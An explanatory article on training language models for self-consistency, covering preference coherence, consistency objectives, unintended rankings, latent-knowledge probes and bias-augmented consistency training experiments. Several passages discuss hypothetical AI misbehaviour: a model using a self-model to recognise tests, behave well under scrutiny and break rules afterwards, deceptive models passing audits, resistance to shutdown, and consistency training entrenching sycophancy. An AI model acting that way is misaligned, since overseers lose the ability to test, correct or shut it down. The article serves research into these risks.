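# Training AI systems directly for consistency: surface agreement, unified preferences and unintended goals

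## What coherence is and how a developer can train for it

Consistency training is any training that rewards an AI model for agreeing with itself on related inputs. Most of the research concerns large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce their own. Suppose a user asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and it correctly answers 7. Another user says he got 14 and asks whether that is correct, and the model agrees. The contradiction is visible only when the two conversations are compared. A developer can put the two prompts side by side during training and subtract a point whenever the answers differ. Over many such pairs, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the answers match more often. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, train models on pairs of this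 kind.

The method began as a way to make answers more reliable, but it is also relevant to an older concern in AI safety, that advanced systems might come to hold a stable set of preferences and act on them. It is still unclear whether training for agreement produces agreement only on the trained cases or a single set of preferences that governs what the model does. It is also unclear whether the training creates or strengthens goals that nobody chose.

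These contradictions are common, at least in models from 2025 and earlier. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from four benchmarks and put them to 13 models, with the randomness in the models' output switched off. On short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when the researchers took its most frequent result across all wordings. Despite the similar totals, the original wording gave a different result from the most frequent one for 14% of the questions, and at least two wordings gave different results for 30%. Some of this may come from rewordings that slightly change the meaning. On school mathematics problems, a stricter filter cut GPT-4.1's mismatch from 3.1% to 2.0%, though GPT-3.5's stayed near 13%. Newer models may do better. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*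 (2026) reports that five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave consistent moral verdicts on nine or ten out of ten pairs of rewordings, but ten pairs are too few to estimate a rate reliably.

### Preferences, coherence and goals

Coherence is a property of preferences, and it is a stronger requirement than agreement between answers to two wordings of a question. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard definitions from decision theory to language models. The researchers describe two outcomes to a model and ask which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. If the model picks a pet parrot over a kayak regardless of which is listed first, it has a preference for the parrot.

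Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or values both equally. A model with no settled ranking of the parrot and the bicycle has incomplete preferences. Preferences are transitive if a model that prefers the parrot to the kayak and the kayak to the bicycle always prefers the parrot to the bicycle too. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive, because they then contain no contradiction and a single set of numbers, called a utility function, can represent them. A utility function could assign 3 to the parrot, 2 to the kayak and 1 to the bicycle. The numbers 30, 2 and 1 would work equally well, since so far only their order matters.

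The expected-utility property extends this to gambles. It holds if the utility of a gamble L equals the average utility of its possible outcomes o, weighted by their probabilities, or U(L) = E[U(o)]. For gambles, the size of the gaps between utilities matters as well as their order. With utilities of 3, 2 and 1, a coin toss between the parrot and the bicycle has a utility of 2, the same as getting the kayak for certain. With 30, 2 and 1, the toss has a utility of 15.5, far above the kayak's 2.

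Actual choices are noisier than this. A model may pick the parrot in eight trials out of ten, so researchers estimate a utility with some random spread for each outcome. They then check how well the estimates predict choices they had set aside.

A model can answer consistently without having coherent preferences, and it can have coherent preferences without pursuing a goal. For example, it could give the same answer to every comparison, however worded, and still prefer the parrot to the kayak, the kayak to the bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot. No utility function could fit those answers, because the parrot would need both a higher and a lower utility than the bicycle.

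A model can have coherent preferences without making any effort to bring about the outcomes it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) estimated utilities for seven models from their choices about lives saved and public policies, and the estimates predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The same models were then asked to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each prompt said that if the text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which came from near the top or bottom of that model's ranking. Judges who could not see the promised outcome chose the text written for the favoured outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, a result consistent with chance. Texts written after a direct appeal to do well won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

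Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts with no sponsor, so the sponsor's cause could affect a model's writing even though the sponsor was fictional. Zhou and Ackerman measured only how well the model wrote, which leaves open whether the same preferences steer it when it can choose between tasks. The property they did not find is usually called *goal-directedness*. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the willingness to use a capability towards a goal, as distinct from having the capability. Most of the models in that evaluation, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed.

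### From competition to the training loss

The older argument for coherence is that incoherent agents waste resources and, under competition, are corrected or replaced. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership for the morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership no better than the $5 one. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, mention the same weakness as a security risk, because a system without stable preferences could be exploited with a Dutch book, a series of bets that are each acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

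Grace lists three ways such losses could lead to coherence. The agent may reform itself, its makers or a selection process may correct it, or coherent rivals may beat it. She does not claim that the pressure is strong, and notes that people still choose incoherently in the Allais paradox, a famous puzzle about gambles, after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Wang and colleagues find that, across 20 models, circular preferences are rarer in more capable models. This correlation does not show that losses or rivals were responsible, since the more capable models also differ in size, data and training.

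A developer can take the second of Grace's routes without waiting for contradictions to cause any losses. If the training loss, the number that training pushes down, includes a penalty for disagreement, each contradiction that turns up in training changes the weights, even if nobody would ever have exploited it. The model doesn't need a rival or any insight into its own contradictions. The drawback is that a training loss covers only the contradictions the developer thought to score, plus any others the training happens to generalise to, whereas a market penalises contradictions that cost money, including ones nobody foresaw.

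Developers already routinely do something close to this. Africa and Mani point to the practice of sampling several answers from a model, selecting among them and training on the selection. The developers of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 all used it.

### The general objective

Ordinary training scores each answer separately, either by the probability that the model gives to a reference answer or by a reward for the answer it produces. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose to score answers in groups. They take related inputs x₁ and x₂, draw an answer to each from the model (y₁ and y₂), and pass all four to a consistency function φ, which in its basic form returns 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they do not. Nothing limits the group to two. For n inputs, training looks for the weights θ that

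maximise L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

where L(θ) is the ordinary objective, E is the average over the answers that the model might give, and λ sets how much agreement counts against everything else. Pres and colleagues write L so that higher is better. A developer who works with a loss, where lower is better, subtracts the φ term from it. Africa and Mani use an equivalent form, a distance between two outputs or two internal states that training tries to shrink.

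The divisor example shows what the second term does. Suppose the model answers 7 to the plain question 90% of the time and 40% of the time when the prompt includes the user's suggestion, and otherwise answers 14. Two independent draws, one from each prompt, agree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the expected value of φ is −0.58. Each percentage point that moves from 14 to 7 under the suggestion adds 0.8 points of agreement, but each percentage point that moves from 7 to 14 on the plain question also adds 0.2. The pull towards the right answer is stronger here only because the model started out mostly right on the plain question. A model that always answers 14 scores as well on φ as one that always answers 7.

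Training therefore needs L, which ties the answers to something outside the model. L also keeps the model from achieving consistency through evasion, such as by declining every question. Some methods instead keep one side of the comparison fixed and train the other to match it. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches a model to give the same answer to a prompt with a misleading cue as it gave without the cue, and activation consistency training (ACT) does the same for the model's internal activations.

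Developers can optimise the objective by using φ as the reward in reinforcement learning. More often, according to Pres and colleagues, they generate answers, use φ to filter out the groups that fail, and fine-tune the model on the rest. The method for computing φ can range from a simple comparison of two strings to a second language model that acts as judge. One objection is that this only moves the difficulty from writing good answers to writing a good φ. Pres and colleagues reply that it is much easier to spot a contradiction than to produce the consistent answer. That is surely true for divisors, but it is less clear when a judge must decide whether a model's behaviour is consistent with a principle the model has stated. Any mistakes the judge makes become part of the training signal.

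The relations that φ can enforce fall into three families. An invariance requires the answer to stay the same when an irrelevant part of the input changes. For example, the model should give the same divisor of 56 and 21 before and after the user's suggestion. An equivariance requires the answer to change in step with the input. In an example from Pres and colleagues, a developer teaches a model the false claim that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and the model should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. The third family requires a model's description of itself to match its behaviour, so a model that claims it would refuse one request and grant another should do so when it receives both. For this family, the developer must also choose whether to change the description to fit the behaviour or the behaviour to fit the description, and only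 the latter changes what the model does for its users.

A rule about rewordings will not by itself make preferences coherent, because it compares answers two at a time and a circle of preferences shows up only across three comparisons. A developer who wants transitive preferences therefore needs a φ that takes three comparisons together and returns −1 for a circle.

### Four tests of depth

If the training succeeds, the average of φ rises close to zero. Two quite different kinds of model could get that score. A model with surface consistency gives answers that agree on the kinds of question it was trained on, but this agreement doesn't extend to other questions or to its actions. A model with unified preferences has a single ordering of outcomes that predicts its choices across wordings, tasks and actions, including those absent from its training. Four tests help to distinguish the two.

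The easiest test is whether training transfers to untrained relations. A developer who trained a model on rewordings can check whether circular preferences also became rarer, or whether the model now infers the consequences of a new fact. New rewordings of new questions do not count, because the model was trained on that relation. Pres and colleagues hope for such transfer and compare it with instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow instructions in formats absent from their training. They offer the comparison as a conjecture, without an experiment.

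Transfer from statements to actions is a harder test, and models without any consistency training often do badly on it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the preferences models state often diverge from their behaviour, as they do in people. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences from a model's answers and uses them to predict its play in the last round of several games. No later moves remain to plan for in that round, so poor foresight cannot explain a wrong prediction. Predictions and play still differed, most consistently over the model's own monetary payoff. Wang and colleagues avoid the gap by requiring their models to carry out whichever task they pick, which makes the choice an action, though a small one.

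A unified set of preferences should also stay stable when a user argues against it, when a conversation grows long, or when another option becomes more convenient. A test of this has to use pressures that differ from the variations in the training data, or it only repeats the training. A preference can also pass the test without being a good one. Africa and Mani expect consistency training to weaken faults that are brittle under such variation and warn that it may strengthen stable faults, so a deeply rooted fault would do well on this test.

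The last test is whether the matching answers have a shared internal cause. It addresses an objection from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, which Grace discusses. Shah's objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that lies twitching on the ground maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Grace replies that the cause of the behaviour matters too, and compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars are still for different reasons, and sooner or later they will probably behave differently.

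Looking inside a language model means examining its activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) has a model navigate a grid, changes the layout without changing the difficulty, and uses probes (small classifiers that read information out of activations) to test whether the model's activations contain information about its goal before and after it reasons. A probe can show that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Altering the activations and checking whether choices in unrelated tasks shift together would give better evidence. Matching activations alone prove little in a model that went through ACT, because the training rewarded that match.

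## What a consistency objective leaves undecided, and how unintended goals could follow

A φ that returns −1 for a circle of preferences penalises the circle but doesn't specify which ranking should replace it. Suppose a model choosing among the earlier parrot (A), kayak (B) and bicycle (C) picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.8 and C over A with probability 0.6. Each question comes in a separate conversation, so the answers are independent. The most likely combination of answers is a circle.

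### Six rankings with the same score

Three comparisons with two possible answers each give eight patterns. Two are circular, and the other six are the possible rankings of three options.

| Answers | Ranking | Probability at the start | Probability with circles removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | A, B, C | 28.8% | 51.4% |
| A over B, C over B, C over A | C, A, B | 10.8% | 19.3% |
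| A over B, C over B, A over C | A, C, B | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| B over A, B over C, C over A | B, C, A | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| B over A, B over C, A over C | B, A, C | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| B over A, C over B, C over A | C, B, A | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | circle | 43.2% | 0% |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | circle | 0.8% | 0% |

At the start, the answers form a circle 44% of the time, so the average of φ is −0.44. One simple repair, which statisticians call conditioning, removes the circles and divides the probability of each of the six rankings by 0.56, which keeps their relative frequencies the same. This raises the probability of A over C from 40% to 70%, so the model now favours the parrot (A) over the bicycle (C), although it used to favour the bicycle and nobody asked for that change. Its strong preferences for A over B and B over C have outweighed its weaker preference for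 C over A.

This hardly matters with toys. But suppose A is finishing a task, B is handing it to another system, and C is stopping because the user asked. The developer probably cares most that the system prefers C to A, and the repair has cut that preference from 60% to 30%.

The common circle has A over B, B over C and C over A. Reversing any one of these answers breaks the circle, but each reversal puts a different option on top. If the model switches to A over C, its ranking becomes A, B, C. Switching to B over A gives B, C, A, and switching to C over B gives C, A, B. All three rankings score a perfect 0 on φ.

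Adding more options doesn't determine which ranking the model learns. Ten options allow 45 comparisons and about 35 trillion patterns of answers, of which 3,628,800 are rankings. A rule against circles excludes nearly all the patterns but gives every ranking the same score, because swapping the names of two options turns one ranking into another without creating a circle. The model's ranking must therefore come from the ordinary objective L, the model's starting probabilities or the details of the training method.

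### Hard constraints, soft penalties and projection

Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine φ with L. With a hard constraint, training maximizes L using only weights that satisfy the relation exactly. In the example, circles must then have zero probability. If the answers are independent, two of the three comparisons must be certain, so that one option always wins or one always loses. This can happen in six ways, and L can distinguish between them only if it contains some information about the three options.

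Ordinary gradient-based training cannot easily enforce a hard constraint, so Pres and colleagues suggest enforcing it when the model generates answers, by discarding any that violate it. In the example, discarding every circle produces the right-hand column of the table, including the reversal.

A soft penalty, the objective L + λ · E[φ] from the previous section, allows some circles to remain if removing them would raise L too much. In the example, moving one percentage point from C over A to A over C lowers the circle rate by 0.7 points. The same shift away from B over C lowers it by 0.5, and away from A over B by 0.4. The penalty therefore pushes hardest against C over A, the weakest of the three preferences. If L includes a strong enough reward for C over A, the model will lose one of the other two instead.

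Posterior regularisation comes from Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*. One of their examples is a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, with little or no labelled data to learn from. The developer may know only that each sentence should contain at least one verb. The method takes the set Q of all distributions that obey the constraint and finds the member q closest to the model's own distribution p. It then adjusts the model towards q and repeats both steps. The objective is to

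maximise L(θ) − min KL(q ‖ p), with the minimum taken over every q in Q

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

Pres and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign before the divergence. They maximise the whole expression, so a plus sign would reward the model for moving away from consistency. The plus sign must be a mistake, because they explain that the model moves towards the consistent distribution. The divergence is a penalty, and Ganchev and colleagues subtract it.

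Ganchev and colleagues also derive a formula for the closest q. It multiplies each pattern's probability by exp(−μv) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here v measures how far the pattern breaks the constraint, and μ is a number the method computes. Their constraints hold only on average, so a few sentences may still lack a verb. But if Q allows no circles at all, μ grows without limit, so the circles lose all their probability and the rankings keep their relative frequencies. This is the same conditioning as before, and the divergence in the example is −ln 0.56, or about 0.58.

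The model cannot copy this q exactly, because the three answers in q depend on one another and a model that answers in separate conversations can match only the frequency of each answer. After one round of fitting, ignoring L, it picks A over B 84% of the time, B over C 66% and A over C 70%, and its answers still form a circle about 20% of the time. A second round raises A over C to 83%, so repeated training strengthens the unintended preference.

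Ganchev and colleagues point out that if Q contains only one distribution, their method becomes ordinary training on labelled data. A rule against circular preferences allows any mixture of the six rankings, so it provides far less information than labels would.

### Solutions that avoid contradiction by saying nothing

Some models could satisfy φ without having meaningful preferences. A model that rates every outcome as equally good has complete and transitive preferences, which can be represented by a utility function that assigns 0 to everything. A model that always prefers the option whose name comes first alphabetically is just as coherent, but it ranks the bicycle above the kayak and the kayak above the parrot without using any information about what they are.

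Pres and colleagues call such outcomes degenerate fixed points, and include evasion through excessive caution as an example. These outcomes may be the easiest to reach when an objective rewards only agreement. Researchers have seen self-training runs collapse into uniform answers.

One remedy is to include L in the objective. The other is to apply consistency training as a later refinement, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This penalty makes a collapse less likely, but it also keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, including its faults. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this risk in one sentence, citing Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

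Consistency training can also make a model too rigid. If φ treats two prompts as equivalent when a sensible person would answer them differently, training removes a useful difference. Pres and colleagues say that if users have different values, a model could collapse to an "average" policy that suits none of them. They suggest a φ that requires agreement within each group of users and allows differences between groups. The developer must then decide in advance which differences are legitimate. Pres and colleagues leave open when consistency makes a model more robust and when it does harm.

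### The same problem in the search for beliefs

Researchers ran into the same difficulty when they used consistency to look for a model's beliefs. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover what a model has learned about the truth even when its output is false. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then trained a probe on the model's activations to give the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. The probe never saw the correct answers, and the model itself did not change. The loss for each question was

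[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. But it is also zero for a degenerate probe that gives 0.5 to everything. The minimum term penalizes that solution, because it is small only when the probe gives at least one of the two versions a probability near zero.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe classified 71.2% of examples correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers added misleading examples to the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. The loss separates the answers into two groups but does not determine which group is "Yes", and Burns and colleagues scored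 whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

According to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), the loss leaves much more than that open. A probe can have zero loss while tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe sets p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero. The paper also proves, using a slightly corrected version of the loss, that for any existing probe and any such property, there is another probe that tracks the property and has the same loss.

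The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that they can be simple or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at identifying whether a review was positive fell to chance (50%). Across 50 random starting points, a substantial number of probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

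In a more natural version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically. So the most prominent feature in the activations determined which consistent answer the probe found. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes this to a step in the original method that removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the final "Yes" or "No". The method then relies on truth being the next most prominent difference, which it may not be.

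Farquhar and colleagues also cite an estimate that a standard statistical method with no consistency loss is about 97–98% as effective as the original probe. If so, the consistency loss contributed little to the probe's good results.

The comparison with consistency training is imperfect, because the probe leaves the model unchanged whereas consistency training alters it. Preferences are also harder to deal with. A researcher can find out that a probe has learned the wrong property by comparing its answers with the facts, but no fact determines whether a model should prefer the parrot or the bicycle, so the developer has to specify which.

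### Whether an incoherent agent would reform itself

A ranking that nobody chose is not yet a goal, but it could become one if an agent notices its own contradictions and reforms itself. Grace lists this among the routes to coherence. However, it is not obvious that an incoherent agent has any reason to reform itself.

To an observer, the assistant bot in Grace's gym example wastes a dollar a week. But by the bot's own preferences, the dollar paid for a series of switches, each of which was an improvement. The bot has no more reason to focus on the lost dollar than on these gains.

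Inconsistent prices lead to a similar problem. If an agent values an apple at both $1 and $2, it will accept a chain of trades that leads from almost any combination of apples and money to almost any other, so it is in effect indifferent between all of them. Such an agent could justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

People with small contradictions in their preferences don't act as if they valued everything equally, and many seem to become more coherent over time. The contradiction may affect only part of what they value, or practical pressures may correct it. Consistency training doesn't depend on the model deciding to become coherent, because it changes the weights directly. If a model did decide to reform itself, it would have to choose between rankings, just as the developer does, and its contradictory preferences would not settle the choice.

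### How many values could become one

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes another route in *Value systematization* (2023). The term refers to a process in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose followers start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. A preference for simplicity drives the process, and what Ngo calls conservatism, a tendency to keep existing values, holds it back.

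The results could be good or bad. An AI that values both obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would want under ideal conditions. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. Both new values are simpler than the lists they replace, and both could make the AI's choices more consistent. Simplicity thus determines which of the consistent sets of preferences left open by φ the AI adopts, but the developer might have chosen a different one.

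Ngo mentions one possible cause. If developers reward an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, it may come to favour intentions that it can describe and justify quickly. Consistency training gives this kind of reward when φ compares self-descriptions with behaviour. A model with many exceptions to its values would need a long description, and each exception left out counts as a mismatch. Training can correct the mismatches by lengthening the description or by removing the exceptions, and removing them changes the model's values.

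The opposite can happen too. If an AI has learned to acquire resources and then trains in settings where money is the only resource, it might end up valuing only money. Ngo calls this value concretisation. Training on a narrow set of comparisons could have the same effect. Ngo admits that the whole idea is speculative.

A commenter on the post doubts that an agent with values X, Y and Z would ever replace them with a simpler value W. They think the agent might use W as a shortcut in planning but would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. One reply is that the original values are often too vague for such a check. A rule against lying, for example, doesn't settle what counts as a lie or what to do when honesty conflicts with another rule. Another suggestion in the comments is that an agent could settle each conflict with a special case and never adopt an overarching value.

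Consistency training on a fixed set of questions does not favour a single principle over a complete list of special cases, because a model with the list contradicts itself no more often than a model with the principle. The principle has an advantage when the list is too long for the network to store easily, or when new questions arrive that the list doesn't cover. Value systematisation, if it happens at all, should therefore be more likely when φ covers many different kinds of question.

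### From a self-model to a goal

Pres and colleagues make a related argument in an appendix on objections to their proposal. A model trained to be consistent across many contexts, periods of time and levels of abstraction could in principle learn each pairing of description and behaviour separately. A more compact solution is to learn a single representation of what the model is, what it tends to do and how people treat it. They stress that consistency does not strictly require such a self-model, but they expect training to favour one more strongly as the consistency constraints grow stronger and more general.

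A self-model would help an AI apply its general knowledge about AI systems to its own situation. For example, an AI that has learned that developers test models before release could recognise that it is being tested. Pres and colleagues write that this ability can support more strategic behaviour over longer periods. They see a danger if training has produced a coherent but unsafe policy, such as appearing well behaved under scrutiny. An AI with that policy could use its self-model to anticipate oversight.

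The argument is weak where it moves from a self-model to a goal. A self-model is information about the system, whereas having a goal means choosing actions because of their effects. Pres and colleagues consider self-descriptions such as "My accuracy on math questions is ~70%". A model needs some representation of itself to make that estimate accurately, but it doesn't need to want a higher score or any other outcome. Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment suggests that even settled preferences don't guarantee a goal. However, the models in that experiment weren't specially trained for broad consistency, so the result doesn't rule out that a self-model could lead to a goal in models that were.

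The argument is more convincing for a model that already pursues outcomes, for example because its developers trained it to complete long tasks. A model that aims to finish a task and can detect when it is being tested could follow the rules during the test and break them afterwards. In this version, the goal comes from the model's other training, and the self-model makes that goal more dangerous.

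An experiment could test whether a better self-model leads to a goal. Researchers could train some copies of a model on rewordings alone and others on a broad range of self-descriptions, giving each the same amount of training. They could then measure how often each copy recognises a test, and how often it acts unasked to bring about outcomes it prefers. If only recognition increased, the training would have produced a better self-model without a goal.

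Training can also turn a self-description into a goal more directly, by changing the model's behaviour to fit the description. Pres and colleagues call this self-alignment and consider it promising because models often describe themselves as better behaved than they are, so matching the description would usually improve their behaviour. But if the description contains an aim nobody chose, the training would push behaviour towards that aim just as strongly. The developer can reduce this risk by writing the description or checking it before training.

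### Easier auditing and doubts about strong coherence

Pres and colleagues don't consider these concerns decisive. They expect a model that reliably describes its own behaviour to be easier to oversee, since an auditor could ask it about deceptive intentions instead of searching for them with adversarial tests. They add that researchers have already recorded at least one case in which a model reported its own misalignment. If φ covers enough situations, a deceptive model also has to keep its false account consistent across all of them, which should get harder as their range grows.

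This works only if φ covers situations where the deception would show. A model that behaves well in every audited case and describes itself as well behaved gets a perfect score, even if it would behave badly elsewhere. Pres and colleagues concede that consistency in observable behaviour or explanations doesn't guarantee honesty. They also warn that plausible explanations easily persuade people, so a φ based on human judgement could reward a convincing account over an accurate one. The auditing benefit therefore depends on tests the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, and a better self-model could make such tests harder to design.

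Another reply questions whether capable systems tend towards a single goal. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), a forum post by Dragon God, defines a strongly coherent system as one that approximately maximises the expected value of a single fixed utility function. According to the post, no human or other animal fits this description, and deep learning is unlikely to produce a system that does. Animals instead have values that influence their decisions in particular contexts. Fear, play and friendship helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, but animals now value them for their own sake. Dragon God describes these claims as low-confidence speculation and asks which training objectives select for coherence. Consistency training is an obvious candidate, but animals provide little evidence about its effects because evolution never penalised contradictions directly.

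Commenters raise serious objections. One expects people to build strongly coherent agents on top of existing AI technology, even if a single neural network isn't one. Dragon God replies that showing such agents are possible doesn't show that they will appear. Another participant answers that systems with changeable values could still build strong optimisers, as people are now trying to do, and that anyone can wrap a mind in a loop that evaluates plans against a fixed goal.

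Another comment on the same post suggests a middle position, in which an agent becomes more coherent as its separate values interfere less with one another. Such an agent would resolve the conflicts it cares about most without ever adopting one utility function for everything. Consistency training could easily produce this result, because a φ that covers only certain conflicts does not train the model to resolve the rest.

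The same disagreement came up in an online discussion of "coherentization", a proposal to fine-tune a model on measures of its own coherence to offset the side effects of reinforcement learning. The person who proposed it argued that if AI systems might one day unify their values in a way that is fatal to people, a gradual change would be safer because researchers could catch early signs. One commenter replied that future AI systems are dangerous largely because they will be coherent. This commenter supported the research for model organisms but opposed using it to fix faults in released models.

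Another commenter doubted that the training would change the behaviour that matters for safety, rather than just making the surface output more consistent. As an easy check, they suggested training a small model to have matching activations across rewordings, then measuring whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) without having trained on any. That would test for transfer, but greater resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't show that the model had acquired a single set of preferences. The proposer's argument for gradual change also assumes that early signs would be visible, but a model that had learned to look well behaved might not show them.

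### Training for incomplete preferences

If complete preferences are part of the danger, a developer could train a model to have gaps in its preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes this as an answer to the shutdown problem, the difficulty of building a useful agent that does not resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states his condition that an agent may prefer one history to another only if the two have the same length. A history is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent can prefer collecting four coins to collecting three in the same amount of time, but it has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, however many coins each would bring.

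No utility function can represent these preferences. Consider a short history with three coins, a long one with three coins and a long one with four. The agent prefers the long history with four coins to the long one with three, so a utility function would have to give it a higher number. But the agent has no preference between the short history and either long one, so the function would also have to give all three the same number. The agent must therefore leave the short history unranked against the long ones, rather than value them equally.

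The gap in the ranking distinguishes the proposal from training an agent to value early and late shutdown equally. If the agent valued them exactly equally, a single extra coin in the long history would give it a reason to prefer a later shutdown. With the gap, adding the coin doesn't create a preference.

According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) try to train agents to behave this way. Their agents move around simple grids, collect coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The reward, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories (DReST), encourages an agent to choose at random between the available game lengths while collecting as many coins as it can within the length it gets. The researchers score the agents on neutrality, which is highest when every possible length is equally likely, and on usefulness, which compares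 the coins collected with the most an agent could collect in that time. These grids are very different from the settings in which people use language models, so success in them would not show whether a language model could learn such gaps and keep them through later training.

Consistency training could remove the gaps. A developer who wanted complete preferences might write a φ that treats "no preference" as equal value. That φ would return −1 for the three histories above, even though the agent was behaving exactly as intended. Rewarding plain agreement between repeated answers would also be a problem. If an agent chooses the later shutdown with probability p, two independent choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement is lowest at p = 0.5, so training would strengthen any small tilt in either direction. At p = 0.55, each further percentage point towards the later shutdown adds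 0.2 points of agreement, and this gain grows as p rises. Training from that point would turn a nearly even choice into a firm preference for staying on. A developer who wants to use both methods would have to leave comparisons between different shutdown times out of φ.

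## Experiments that train one answer across different wordings and cues

Much of the experimental work on consistency training uses a simpler requirement than a rule against circular preferences. Researchers take a question, add a cue that shouldn't change the answer, such as the user's guess, and train the model to respond as it did without the cue. The model's own response to the plain question is the training target, so the developer doesn't have to choose among many equally consistent solutions. But the model can only learn to repeat what it already does on plain questions, including any wrong answers.

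### Training on the response to the plain question

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT for language models in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They wanted to make a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, more trustworthy. When a user suggests a wrong answer, a model often produces plausible reasoning for that answer without mentioning the suggestion.

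The researchers put plain questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and recorded its reasoning and answers. They then added a suggestion to each question and fine-tuned the model to give the recorded response to the altered question. The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning, called cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | altered prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here y is the recorded response, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and p is the probability the model in training gives each token. The recorded response stays fixed while the weights change, and nobody checks whether it is correct. In the earlier divisor example, the model answers 14 to the plain question 10% of the time, so about 10% of its targets would be 14. The suggestion points to a random option, which is sometimes the right one, because the aim is to make the model ignore suggestions rather than contradict them.

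Chua and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 of its own responses, and added 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its ability to follow instructions. As a control, they trained another copy on responses to plain prompts only. They measured how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it, using questions from datasets not in the training. To test the effects of asking "Are you sure?" and of reordering the options, they measured how often the answer changed.

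| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes an example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two options swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

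The BCT model resisted several cues it wasn't trained on. Some of the improvement came from fine-tuning in general, since the control gained 5 of the 16 points on untrained cues. Varying the wording of the suggestions in the training data also helped. When the researchers used one wording instead of 64 slightly different ones, the reduction on untrained cues shrank from 37% to 20%.

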